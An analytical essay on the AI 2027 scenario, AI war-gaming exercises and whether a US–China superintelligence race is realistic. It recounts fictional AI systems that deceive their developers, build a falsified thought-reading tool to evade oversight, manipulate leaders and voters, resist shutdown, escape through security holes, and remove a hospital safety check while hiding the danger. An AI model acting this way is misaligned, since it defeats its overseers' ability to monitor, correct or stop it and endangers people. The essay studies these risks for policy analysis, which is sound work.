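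The slowdown ending partly supports him, since the outside researchers soon establish that Agent-4 has been lying. But OpenBrain vets these researchers and brings them into the secret project, and their findings do not depend on public knowledge of it. The benefit comes from more expertise, which a government could in principle arrange without publishing anything.

### What the leak changes

Americans dislike AI long before the leak. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington. By July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved human-level AI, 60% of the public disapproves of the company and 25% approves. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on winning the race.

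The leaked memo gives people something more specific to object to. The newspaper article describes a particular AI, signs that it is deceiving its makers, and tests of its ability to help with biological weapons. Congress issues subpoenas to officials, executives and alignment researchers. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. Alexander told Patel that the whistleblower is a big part of the story, because the government pays attention afterwards.

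In AI 2027, the whistleblower's leak is only part of the reason the government steps in. White House officials were already nervous about the pace of progress and feared that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful. After the leak, they set up the joint committee and announce that OpenBrain had been out of control but is now under proper oversight. They also consider replacing the chief executive, but back down when OpenBrain's employees protest. The protest is a clear case of public pressure changing a decision before the story splits, and it keeps in place a chief executive who wants to continue at almost full speed.

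Kokotajlo told Patel that the committee results from a bargain. The president can threaten to take over the company under emergency powers, and the chief executive can threaten to fight him in court and in public. Instead of carrying out these threats, they sign a contract that sets out who decides what. The company can therefore use publicity as leverage too, and fear of a public fight helps lead to a private agreement.

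The memo, the article, the outcry and the subpoenas all come before the branch point, so they are the same in both endings. *AI 2027* attributes the vote in the slowdown ending to "immense public pressure" and to the committee members' own fears of misalignment. But in the race ending, the members face the same pressure, hear the same briefing and vote 6–4 the other way. The scenario can't show what effect publicity has, because it has no version without the leak for comparison.

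Suppose *s*₁ is the chance of a slowdown after a leak, and *s*₀ is the chance of a slowdown without one. The two endings imply only that the authors consider both votes possible after a leak, so *s*₁ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. They leave *s*₀ completely open. A slowdown then raises the chance that alignment succeeds from *q* to *p*, so if the leak matters only by making a slowdown more likely, it raises that chance by

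(*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*p* − *q*)

For example, if a leak raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 50%, and a slowdown raises the chance of alignment by 10 percentage points, the leak raises the chance of alignment by 4 points. These hypothetical numbers show how a leak could have a large effect on a vote but a small one on survival.

Without the leak, OpenBrain's leaders would probably have made the decision alone, or with a president who depended on them for information. The leak helped bring government officials into the decision, so disclosure may be necessary for a slowdown. But it isn't sufficient, at least by the authors' view of what is plausible, because the race ending has the same disclosure and no slowdown.

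The authors' belief in openness rests on arguments made outside the scenario, not on a comparison of its two endings. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which appeared in the same month as the scenario, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy makes it more likely both that people lose control of AI and that a few people gain too much power. He writes that he had kept a draft of the piece for a year. Openness is now only part of his preferred plan. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he named buying time as the plan's first principle and total research transparency as its second.

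### Public pressure after the vote

In November 2027, the president refuses to negotiate a pause, though most Americans want him to. Voters can't punish him in time, because the next presidential election is a year away and AI 2027 says people will probably lose their last plausible chance of control in December.

In the slowdown ending, humans can keep up with events for longer, so there are more chances to see what effect public opinion has. By March 2028, most voters want AI development to stop, and the vice president is campaigning for president on the claim that the administration prevented OpenBrain from creating a dangerous superintelligence. Development continues, and OpenBrain completes a superintelligence the following month.

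Voters have more success on matters that do not slow the race. Congress approves payments for people who have lost their jobs, and the oversight committee gives both major parties equal access to Safer-3 as a campaign adviser. Some committee members act from idealism, but there is also an implicit threat that someone will go to the press if the committee tries to choose the next president. The prospect of disclosure restrains these powerful people, but equal access is a much easier concession than a pause because it does not weaken their position against China.

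AI 2027 also cites public support for a deal as a reason for the treaty of July 2028, along with general unease about the speed of progress and the AIs' persuasive case that each side can verify the other's compliance. By then the AIs on both sides want the treaty, so it's hard to know whether public opinion made any difference.

It is also hard to say how far public opinion is still the public's own. In May 2028 the government releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. The vice president trails badly in March and leads by five points in September. He has also benefited from the treaty and from the release of more information, so the AI may not account for much of this gain. But if officials can use AI to make voters more content, they have less reason to fear public pressure. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control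 the AIs, the vice president replies that Congress is too slow, and this mostly satisfies voters.

### When AI advice replaces human judgement

In the race ending, nobody decides to hand control to the AIs. Agent-5 knows what kinds of evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test the researchers can check, then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

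AI 2027 says that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 supports a view that the committee already holds, and it is extremely useful. By December 2027 senior politicians, officials and military leaders have access to it, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. Some critics notice that its advice plays down arguments against its own interests, but people ignore these critics because they remember earlier warnings about AI disasters that did not happen.

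People could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December, which is partly why it doesn't attempt a coup, but they have no reason for doing so that their leaders would accept. In Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that even if building a robot economy took five years instead of one, the extra time would not help much if the AIs kept the White House and the companies happy throughout. He asked how anyone would use those years to turn the situation around.

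The timing of a disclosure therefore matters a great deal. The October leak comes while officials still form their own opinion of Agent-4, about two months before the authors think control is lost. If someone leaked the same memo in the spring of 2028, officials would probably ask Agent-5 what to make of it.

In the slowdown ending, people come to depend on AI in much the same way. By February 2028 OpenBrain's chief executive discusses most of his decisions with Safer-3, and the president asks it about geopolitics. It prepares full reports on the hundred questions they are most likely to ask next. The president still makes a real choice that month, when he decides to race. By June the AIs are steering both sides of the talks at a summit with China. Some American delegates wear earpieces that give them Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops.

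AI 2027 gives no date on which people lose control in this ending, because Safer-4 is aligned and obeys the committee. But American leaders can check its advice hardly any better than they can check Agent-5's in the other ending. They do better because Safer-4's advice is honest. The Chinese leaders trust DeepCent-2 just as much, and it betrays them.

### Is a single vote realistic?

Two people could have swung the vote, so it looks like a plot device for giving the story two endings. Patel raised a broader version of this worry with the authors. He compared their scenario to a hash function, a calculation whose output changes completely when the input changes slightly, and said it is important to know how much the conclusion depends on each part of the story. Kokotajlo agreed.

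*AI 2027*'s assumption that a small number of people would make the decisive choices is fairly easy to defend. Kokotajlo told Douthat that there would probably be between one and three armies of superintelligent AIs, each under the nearly complete control of a chief executive. He expects the White House to demand a share of this power, which would lead to something like an oligarchy. People in the industry have worried about such concentrated power for years. *AI 2027* quotes an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, tells Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the company's goal includes avoiding "an AGI dictatorship".

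The narrow margin is harder to defend, because most of the committee's members would lose power by slowing down. Inconclusive evidence can easily divide a committee, but a vote of 8–2 to continue seems at least as likely as 6–4. Kokotajlo told Patel that by default he expects the leading project to carry on smoothly "without any serious refocusing". By deciding both endings with a 6–4 vote, AI 2027 makes a slowdown look closer to an even chance than he seems to believe.

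Assuming a single vote may also be too pessimistic, because there could be many warnings and chances to stop. If there were five independent chances, each with a 20% probability of leading to a slowdown, the probability of at least one slowdown would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But the chances would not be independent, since mostly the same people would face similar incentives each time. Kokotajlo expects more warning signs after the first, but he expects them to be harder to act on because by then the AIs will be more capable, the economy will depend on them, and reports of new Chinese weapons will have frightened everyone.

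Alexander gave Patel another reason to doubt that repeated warnings would help. Ten years ago, he said, people would have called an AI lying to them alarming. Now AIs lie all the time, he said, and people shrug because they understand how the training caused it. He expects that each new failure will perhaps make the news before the company trains it away, and that one of them will eventually be the last that anyone worries about. If he is right, frequent disclosures could make the public less alarmed about each one.

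Even a vote to slow down would not guarantee a good outcome. Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, partly because avoiding it requires the United States to slow down enough to solve alignment without letting China take the lead, and requires the people in charge to share power and involve Congress. Alexander, who put the chance at about 20%, told Patel that he and his co-authors favour transparency and involving more people partly because it is hard to predict which small change will matter. This is an argument for openness as a precaution, and it doesn't depend on whether the leak influenced the vote.

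## What happens when people act out the race?

*AI 2027* scripts how every committee member votes. When people play the roles themselves in a tabletop exercise, they usually race. They put off safety research, steal from each other and start negotiating seriously when little time is left. These games provide less evidence about whether publicity would change anything, because the organisers report no comparison of the same game with and without it.

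### How Intelligence Rising works

One of the best-documented exercises is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of free-form role play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. A game usually has 8 to 12 players, who form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies, for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

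In each turn, a team divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which. It also chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a bribe or a cyberattack. Because there are only two, the team has to prioritize. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and they can keep an action secret even afterwards. A facilitator then works out all the results at once, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

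Radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. Teams can fund safety research before they reach it, but a dice roll ultimately decides whether the AI is safe. If several teams build it, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome.

This rule makes a tie dangerous. If each system is safe with probability *s* and *n* teams finish, all the systems are safe with probability

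*s*ⁿ

If each finisher's roll has a hypothetical 70% chance of success (*s*), the chance of a good ending is 70% with one finisher, 49% with two and 34% with three. Ties are common, sometimes because one team publishes a breakthrough that everyone can build on. Separate rolls probably exaggerate the danger, because real companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. A second system would therefore add less risk than a second roll does.

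### A chip ban in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* follows one game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within the first hour, the American team stops all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI, a decision many real officials would defend. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, tells the players that it has raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the game it is 2026, and the two nuclear powers are close to a confrontation.

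The odds of an invasion would rise because the American team's ban unintentionally removes one of China's reasons for restraint. Taiwan has the world's most advanced chip factories. While China can buy their chips, an invasion would endanger its own supply as well as America's. Suppose a war would do China *W* in harm, and losing the chips would add another *C*. Before the ban, an invasion would do *W* + *C* in harm. After the ban, China has already lost the chips, so an invasion would add only *W*, and it would still hurt the Americans.

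Real events are a partial check on this reasoning. The United States introduced sweeping chip controls in 2022, and China did not invade. But those controls were less complete than the ban in the game, and one case without a war can't show that the risk stayed the same.

In the next turn, research goes well and human-level AI comes within reach by 2027. None of the teams has spent anything on safety research. Gruetzemacher warns them that a catastrophe is now only a matter of time, if they manage to avoid a war first. The players still distrust each other and keep putting their resources into more capable AI. Later in 2027, one team deploys a powerful model without being sure it is safe. The model improves itself, escapes through security holes it finds, and eventually wipes out humanity with nanotechnology.

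So this game does not end in the war that the ban made more likely. The ban may have deepened the distrust, but there was no second game in which the Americans kept selling chips, so it is unknown whether the teams would have cooperated without the ban.

The players knew about the danger because the moderator had told them directly, but they had no assurance about the other teams' intentions. If the same is true of governments, publishing evidence that AI is dangerous would do less to stop a race than showing each side what the other is doing.

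### Patterns across 43 games

Much the same happens in other games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that technology companies spend a lot of time persuading governments, including the rival government, that AI safety matters, but give it low priority themselves. Companies close to the top of the technology tree either ignore safety until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. Every team gains if the final system is safe, but a team that pays for the research alone falls behind, so each waits for another to go first. At the end, they hurriedly buy whatever safety technologies are still missing.

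Even when all research is public, the companies in these games almost always race to advance their technology as fast as they can. This is only weak evidence against the idea that openness calms a race, because the facilitators don't say how often companies race when research is secret. Publication in these games also usually comes without an agreement to slow down, so competitors see how close they are to each other but have no reason to stop.

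Publication can expose the leader to attack as well. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader from completing radically transformative AI. It may have learned of the project from published research, or just as easily from spies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets is among the most common events in the games, so a leader who publishes nothing is still at risk of discovery.

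Players form national blocs without being told to. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sit at the same table and plan their turns together, even though the facilitator introduced them as separate teams. The American government has to spend its early turns winning over its companies. Conflict over Taiwan comes up often but seldom decides the outcome, because disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it.

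In Intelligence Rising games, governments usually react to problems after companies have caused them. Sometimes they take strong action on safety early and then lose interest. AI becomes the decisive issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and then near the end. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, public opposition grows but comes too late to stop anything. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Intelligence Rising was deliberately designed so that companies race ahead unless governments act early.

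Agreements tend to come late. When a race ends in negotiations, there is usually too little time to reach a settlement that satisfies both states. Even when players sign an agreement, they often break it in the closing minutes. The facilitators see duplicity in most games, and give the example of a company that signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then secretly advances it anyway. The best results come when players recognise the problem early, build trust over years and agree on rigorous verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolls a die at the end, because an AI can still be unsafe when everyone obeys the treaty.

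Running the games made the facilitators worry more that fears about AI could set off a direct military conflict. It also led them to think that a successful agreement has to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. By that standard, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a poor model, since its treaty leads to the fall of the Chinese government.

### Officials in a crisis

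All the players in RAND's Infinite Potential exercises are on the same side. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND picks 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge and gives them two hours and two turns to deal with a crisis. In the national security versions, they play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

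Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. When the first results came out, Rich Girven counted 52 runs over the previous year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

RAND writes the crisis for both turns in advance, and nobody plays China. The exercises can therefore show what officials would want to know and what they would recommend, but not how a rival would respond or whether a different choice would have prevented the disaster.

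Six groups played a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, they learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked the government for support.

Predd and colleagues report that players with the same intelligence made opposite recommendations, depending on what they already feared. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

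Both groups needed to know whether the technical claims were true. A company that asks for public money has a reason to exaggerate, and a Chinese deadline of 12 months may be propaganda or a mistake. Players wanted the government itself to be able to judge such claims quickly. When they expected a first-mover advantage, players wanted an aggressive response, which would have had to bypass the government's normal procedures. This is a bad sign for public debate, because belief in a decisive lead makes people want to skip the stages at which debate could take place.

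Four groups played the Robot Insurgency scenario, which opens with a massive cyberattack on the United States. The government can't tell who is behind it. About a week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they suspected. Those who blamed China wanted responses incompatible with those of players who blamed terrorists or a rogue AI. A wrong guess could mean retaliating against an innocent country. The players also recognised that the government has little of the necessary expertise, because most AI specialists work for companies, and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour.

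Of the published exercises, this one comes closest to testing how information changes decisions, because the same people face the crisis before and after learning its cause. But by the second turn, the AI agents are also undermining economies and armed forces, so players who change course may be reacting to the damage rather than to what they learned. And because the information goes to officials, the result supports telling the government more, which a company could do without informing the public.

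RAND has also used the format for other dangers. Ten groups, with 119 participants, dealt with the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create, according to RAND's report on the Viral Uplift scenario. In another 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, people from government, business and civil society faced economic and social disruption. Players in nearly every one of these games warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, according to RAND's November 2026 report. Those games are about coping with the effects of AI at home, so they can't show whether a frightened public would slow down a race with China.

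### Real officials and an artificial opponent

Most people who play a president or a minister in these exercises have never been one, but serving officials have also run such exercises. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, started a planning process in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. He told TIME that officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other under different circumstances. The defence, state, energy and commerce departments took part, as did the offices responsible for science policy and national intelligence. These officials were probably the most realistic players, but the details are classified, and Sullivan won't say how the exercises ended.

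Members of Congress have no say in the decisive choices of *AI 2027*, but some of them took part in a war game in July 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, invited members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that a group from both parties played Washington, while an AI agent played Beijing. The agent's training covered Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that the game was about Taiwan and that the lawmakers had to decide how to respond to simulated attacks on American infrastructure.

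An AI opponent is useful because it can play the same position against one group after another, which is tiring and expensive for human experts. But it's doubtful that it would make the same decisions as the Chinese leadership. An agent trained on past cyber operations can draw on them when it chooses a target, but no government has ever decided whether to stop building superintelligence, so the agent has much less evidence to guide that choice. CSIS could test how far the agent's judgement differs from a person's by giving the same position to specialists on China and comparing their choices with the agent's.

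### A workshop in Ottawa

Some scenario exercises have no opposing sides. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met for a day in Ottawa at the invitation of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister. They worked through five situations the world might be in by 2030.

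Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the five scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest scenario, AI stalls at about its present level. In the second, AI is more advanced but still short of human level, and people gradually hand over too many decisions to it. The other three involve superintelligence. The main danger is an extremely fast AI-driven war if several countries or companies each control a superintelligence, worldwide tyranny if only one actor does, and extinction if nobody can.

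Players in a race easily confuse the dangers they face. Winning would remove the danger of war between equals, but it would create the danger of tyranny and do nothing about an AI that its owner can't control. The report therefore recommends preventing anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. It also recommends that governments consult citizens on how much risk to accept, which gives the public a more definite role than any of the games do.

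Participants in the Ottawa workshop recommended cooperation, while teams in Intelligence Rising mostly raced. They were different people with different tasks, so the contrast proves little. But the workshop participants risked nothing by recommending cooperation, whereas a team in the game that stops to cooperate can lose to one that doesn't. A government would be in much the same position as that team.

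### How the race ends

The AI Futures Project, whose four-hour game informed *AI 2027*, predicts on its website that the international race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". It argues that, by default, the leading country gains a decisive technological and military advantage, and the country that is behind then has to fight, bargain or give in.

Without figures on how often the project's games end in each of these ways, the prediction rests on an argument about incentives, which assumes that one country pulls clearly ahead. In Intelligence Rising, however, several teams often reach the top of the technology tree in the same final turn.

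That contrast may be partly an effect of the rules. In a turn-based game, players who finish in the same turn are tied. If each turn represents a year, a two-month lead disappears, though in *AI 2027* a lead that size is enough to alarm both governments. The AI Futures Project's conclusion depends on such a lead being decisive, which turn-based games are badly suited to test.

### What the games can prove

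The results of Intelligence Rising come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study. For 17 of the 43 games, a facilitator had filled in a form afterwards, and for about a quarter there was also a report to the client. For many of the rest, they had to rely on memory, which favours dramatic endings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a facilitator can steer the story. They therefore report their findings in terms such as "often" and "in quite a few games" rather than as percentages.

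The players are not typical either. At least 39 of the games included AI experts or people training to work in the field. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry a lot about AI. Half of the other 38 were played in university courses, other training courses or student groups. Of the 35 games with a known location, 21 were in Britain, 7 were in the United States and none was in China. Facilitators noticed that even Americans found it difficult to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, so playing a member of the Politburo is presumably at least as difficult for a British student.

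Players who worry about AI race anyway in these games, even though one might expect them to be more careful than real leaders. They may race because the incentives are strong enough to overcome their convictions, because people take more risks when nobody can die, or because the victory conditions reward racing, and the games can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the conclusions also follow from the rules. TIME points out that Intelligence Rising is based on the assumptions that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. If those assumptions are wrong, the game's endings are wrong too. Gruetzemacher told the magazine that he hopes players leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. A game can give players that sense without being a reliable forecast.

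Scenario exercises can mislead when people treat them as evidence of the threat they depict. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises AI companies that rehearse for the aftermath of a huge cyberattack. He thinks they are following a script that cybersecurity policy has used for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only disaster, or fear of it, will make Washington act. News media then treat the scenario itself as a sign of the threat. RAND's exercises start from a similar premise, since their designers think American policy on AGI will develop mainly through crises. But the designers are more careful about drawing conclusions from the exercises. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will require enough runs of the same scenario.

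### Has anyone tested the effect of publicity?

To test whether publicity matters, organisers would have to run the same game many times and change only what the public knows, or only what the rival knows. None of the exercises described here has that design. In Intelligence Rising, the teams decide what to keep secret, so if secretive games end badly, the secrecy may not be the cause. A team may hide its research because it is ahead or because it already plans to break a treaty, and either could affect the outcome.

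A proper test would also need a lot of games. Suppose a leak doubled the share of games in which the players agree to slow down, from 30% to 60%. With *n* games in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically throws off the result, is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / *n*)

With 10 games in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 21 percentage points, so even a 30-point difference could easily be a coincidence. With 50 games in each group, the standard error falls to about 9.5 points, and a 30-point difference is unlikely to be a coincidence. An organisation that has run hundreds of simulations could run these 100 games, if it used a single scenario and let the players' choices affect the outcome.

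Somebody would also have to play the public. In the early, free-form version of Intelligence Rising, the designers tried adding other teams. They dropped those that could neither build advanced AI nor directly regulate it, because these teams had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. Outsiders may really matter that little, but the result also depends on the rules, since a team of voters can do only what the facilitator allows. It will matter a great deal if it can remove a president or shut down a data centre, but not if it can only protest. The organisers would therefore have to decide before the game how much power the public has, which is a large part of what they would be trying to find out.

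## Is the two-power race that the scenarios assume realistic?

The October vote in *AI 2027* is difficult because of four assumptions: by then AI progress is extremely fast, China is trying to win and is close behind, one American company leads all its competitors, and a short lead could decide who holds power. If one of these is false, the committee may face no dilemma, or its vote may not determine the outcome.

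### Speed: a weak model and a plausible date

*AI 2027* came with a computer model of when AI would outdo human programmers. titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that name, checked both the code and the text. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* describes so many faults in the model that it is almost as long as the write-up it criticises.

One of the model's two methods extends a trend in time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that would take a human researcher an hour. The authors started from a horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to plain exponential growth, and about 40% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, *n* doublings take

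4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, no matter how weak the AI is at the start or how hard the final task is. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, although the median date was 2035.

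A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the authors had a reason for choosing one that speeds up. They argued that, for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubts that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has many more of them for short tasks than for long ones. The authors also allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure, though it affects the result more than almost any other. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised changes. He and Kokotajlo still considered superhuman programming by 2027 a serious possibility.

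The critique weakens the model more than the forecast, because the forecasters had not relied on the model alone. The model's median date for superhuman programming was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030. In August 2026, he wrote for the AI Futures Project that 2030 now looked more accurate.

The forecasts have since been partly tested. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. By mid-2025 the best AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI Futures Project averaged the results by category because nearly half of the predictions concern compute. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75% instead of 65%.

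By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that rise may come from leaving its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly, out of the scoring. The project also graded its own work both times. Still, the forecast got the direction right and was somewhat too fast, which is a respectable result for a story that many readers took for science fiction.

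The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings of an outside research group's 11-week study of the company. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and the researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

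Few outsiders can check these numbers. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may speed up messier work less.

Kokotajlo's group brought its dates forward because of the finding. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now estimate that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their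 models.

They say this puts reality five months ahead of their story. A cruder conversion would put it only two or three months ahead. That conversion assumes compute and algorithms each contribute half of AI progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4. In the story, the multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

All the forecasters in the group now think that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of the methods extrapolate from the same company's recent data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He notes that small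 changes in an accelerating trend can move the date a lot. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

By the end of 2026, the year in the title looks more plausible than it did when titotal wrote, but nobody has observed anything like the speed of progress at the story's branch point. At Anthropic's present pace, a one-month pause gives up about two months of progress at the old rate. In the story, with a multiplier of 50, it gives up about 25 months of overall progress. The committee's dilemma depends on most of that increase happening.

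In a variant of the story, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, Steven Veld argues that many of the same dynamics would play out in 2030 or 2035, because they depend mostly on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research.

### Is China racing?

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader commits the state to the race in mid-2026. When that date came, the AI Futures Project counted the prediction as a miss. Its members said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard by then if Beijing had merged the companies' projects and prioritised acquiring compute. A government could decide in secret to pursue superintelligence, but the companies involved would almost certainly know about a reorganisation on this scale.

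China's public plans also emphasize using AI widely rather than racing to superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set targets for how widely the country should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but set none for superintelligence. A government that wants AI in factories and hospitals will still buy chips and train powerful models, so China's spending alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing superintelligence.

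Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They find much more open talk of a race in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has stressed that it is important to slow geopolitical rivals.

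Critics of talk about a US–China race think it can create the race it describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, titled an essay on the subject "The most dangerous fiction". Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, foresees "no winners, many losers" in the title of his. As in earlier arms races, each side reacts to what it expects of the other. American officials expect China to race, so they drop safety rules and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials see a rival trying to gain permanent superiority and decide they must compete, which gives American officials the evidence they lacked at the start.

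Supporters of a fast American programme can answer that China would join the race anyway once it saw what AI could do, and that American talk affects only when it starts. The November findings about Anthropic are public, so Chinese officials can read them too. The AI Futures Project already supposed in August that some Chinese officials, like people elsewhere, had begun to take advanced AI more seriously.

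Beijing's response to American restraint would distinguish these views, but the United States has not tried restraint. The charge against race talk is therefore hard to prove, and American officials cannot cite a failed attempt at restraint as a reason for racing.

China can be close behind the United States in AI without aiming for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six-month gap in mid-2026 in its scenario. It still considers the scenario's 12% figure for China's share of the world's AI compute reasonable, although Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was less than half that.

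The gap later shrinks to two months in the story, mainly because China steals Agent-2. Such a theft needs a capable intelligence service and a poorly protected company, which are easier to find than a national commitment to superintelligence. According to the same August assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI are both below the security level its authors had predicted, because agents built on current AI can get past their defences. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trained an AI better than human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and possibly the weights.

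The evidence therefore fits a close follower better than a determined rival. A rival with its own programme would carry on if the leader paused, but a follower that mainly copies would have less to copy, so the leader would lose less by pausing than the opponents of a pause in the story assume.

### Several American companies, close together

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a lead of three to nine months over its American competitors. Less than a year after publishing the scenario, AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top companies at zero to two months. A reader replied that it may no longer make sense to speak of a leader, because different companies are ahead in different fields.

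Veld's variant explores what would follow. It differs from *AI 2027* in two main ways: OpenBrain's competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists when people decide to shut it down. The AI Futures Project helped develop the story and considers its events at least plausible.

Because the companies need revenue to keep up with each other, they sell powerful models early. A hospital network uses one of these models, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicines. To make the software faster, the AI removes a safety check, and four patients die. Its records show that it knew of the danger and told nobody. Protests follow, and Congress requires the companies to hand over the weights of their best models for security tests.

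NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris keeps its AI reasoning in readable English for longer than its rivals do, which slows Elaris down. It then uses NeuroMorph's research to train a faster model, Elara-3, that turns out to be mostly aligned. OpenBrain devotes 3% of its compute to safety and produces Agent-4.

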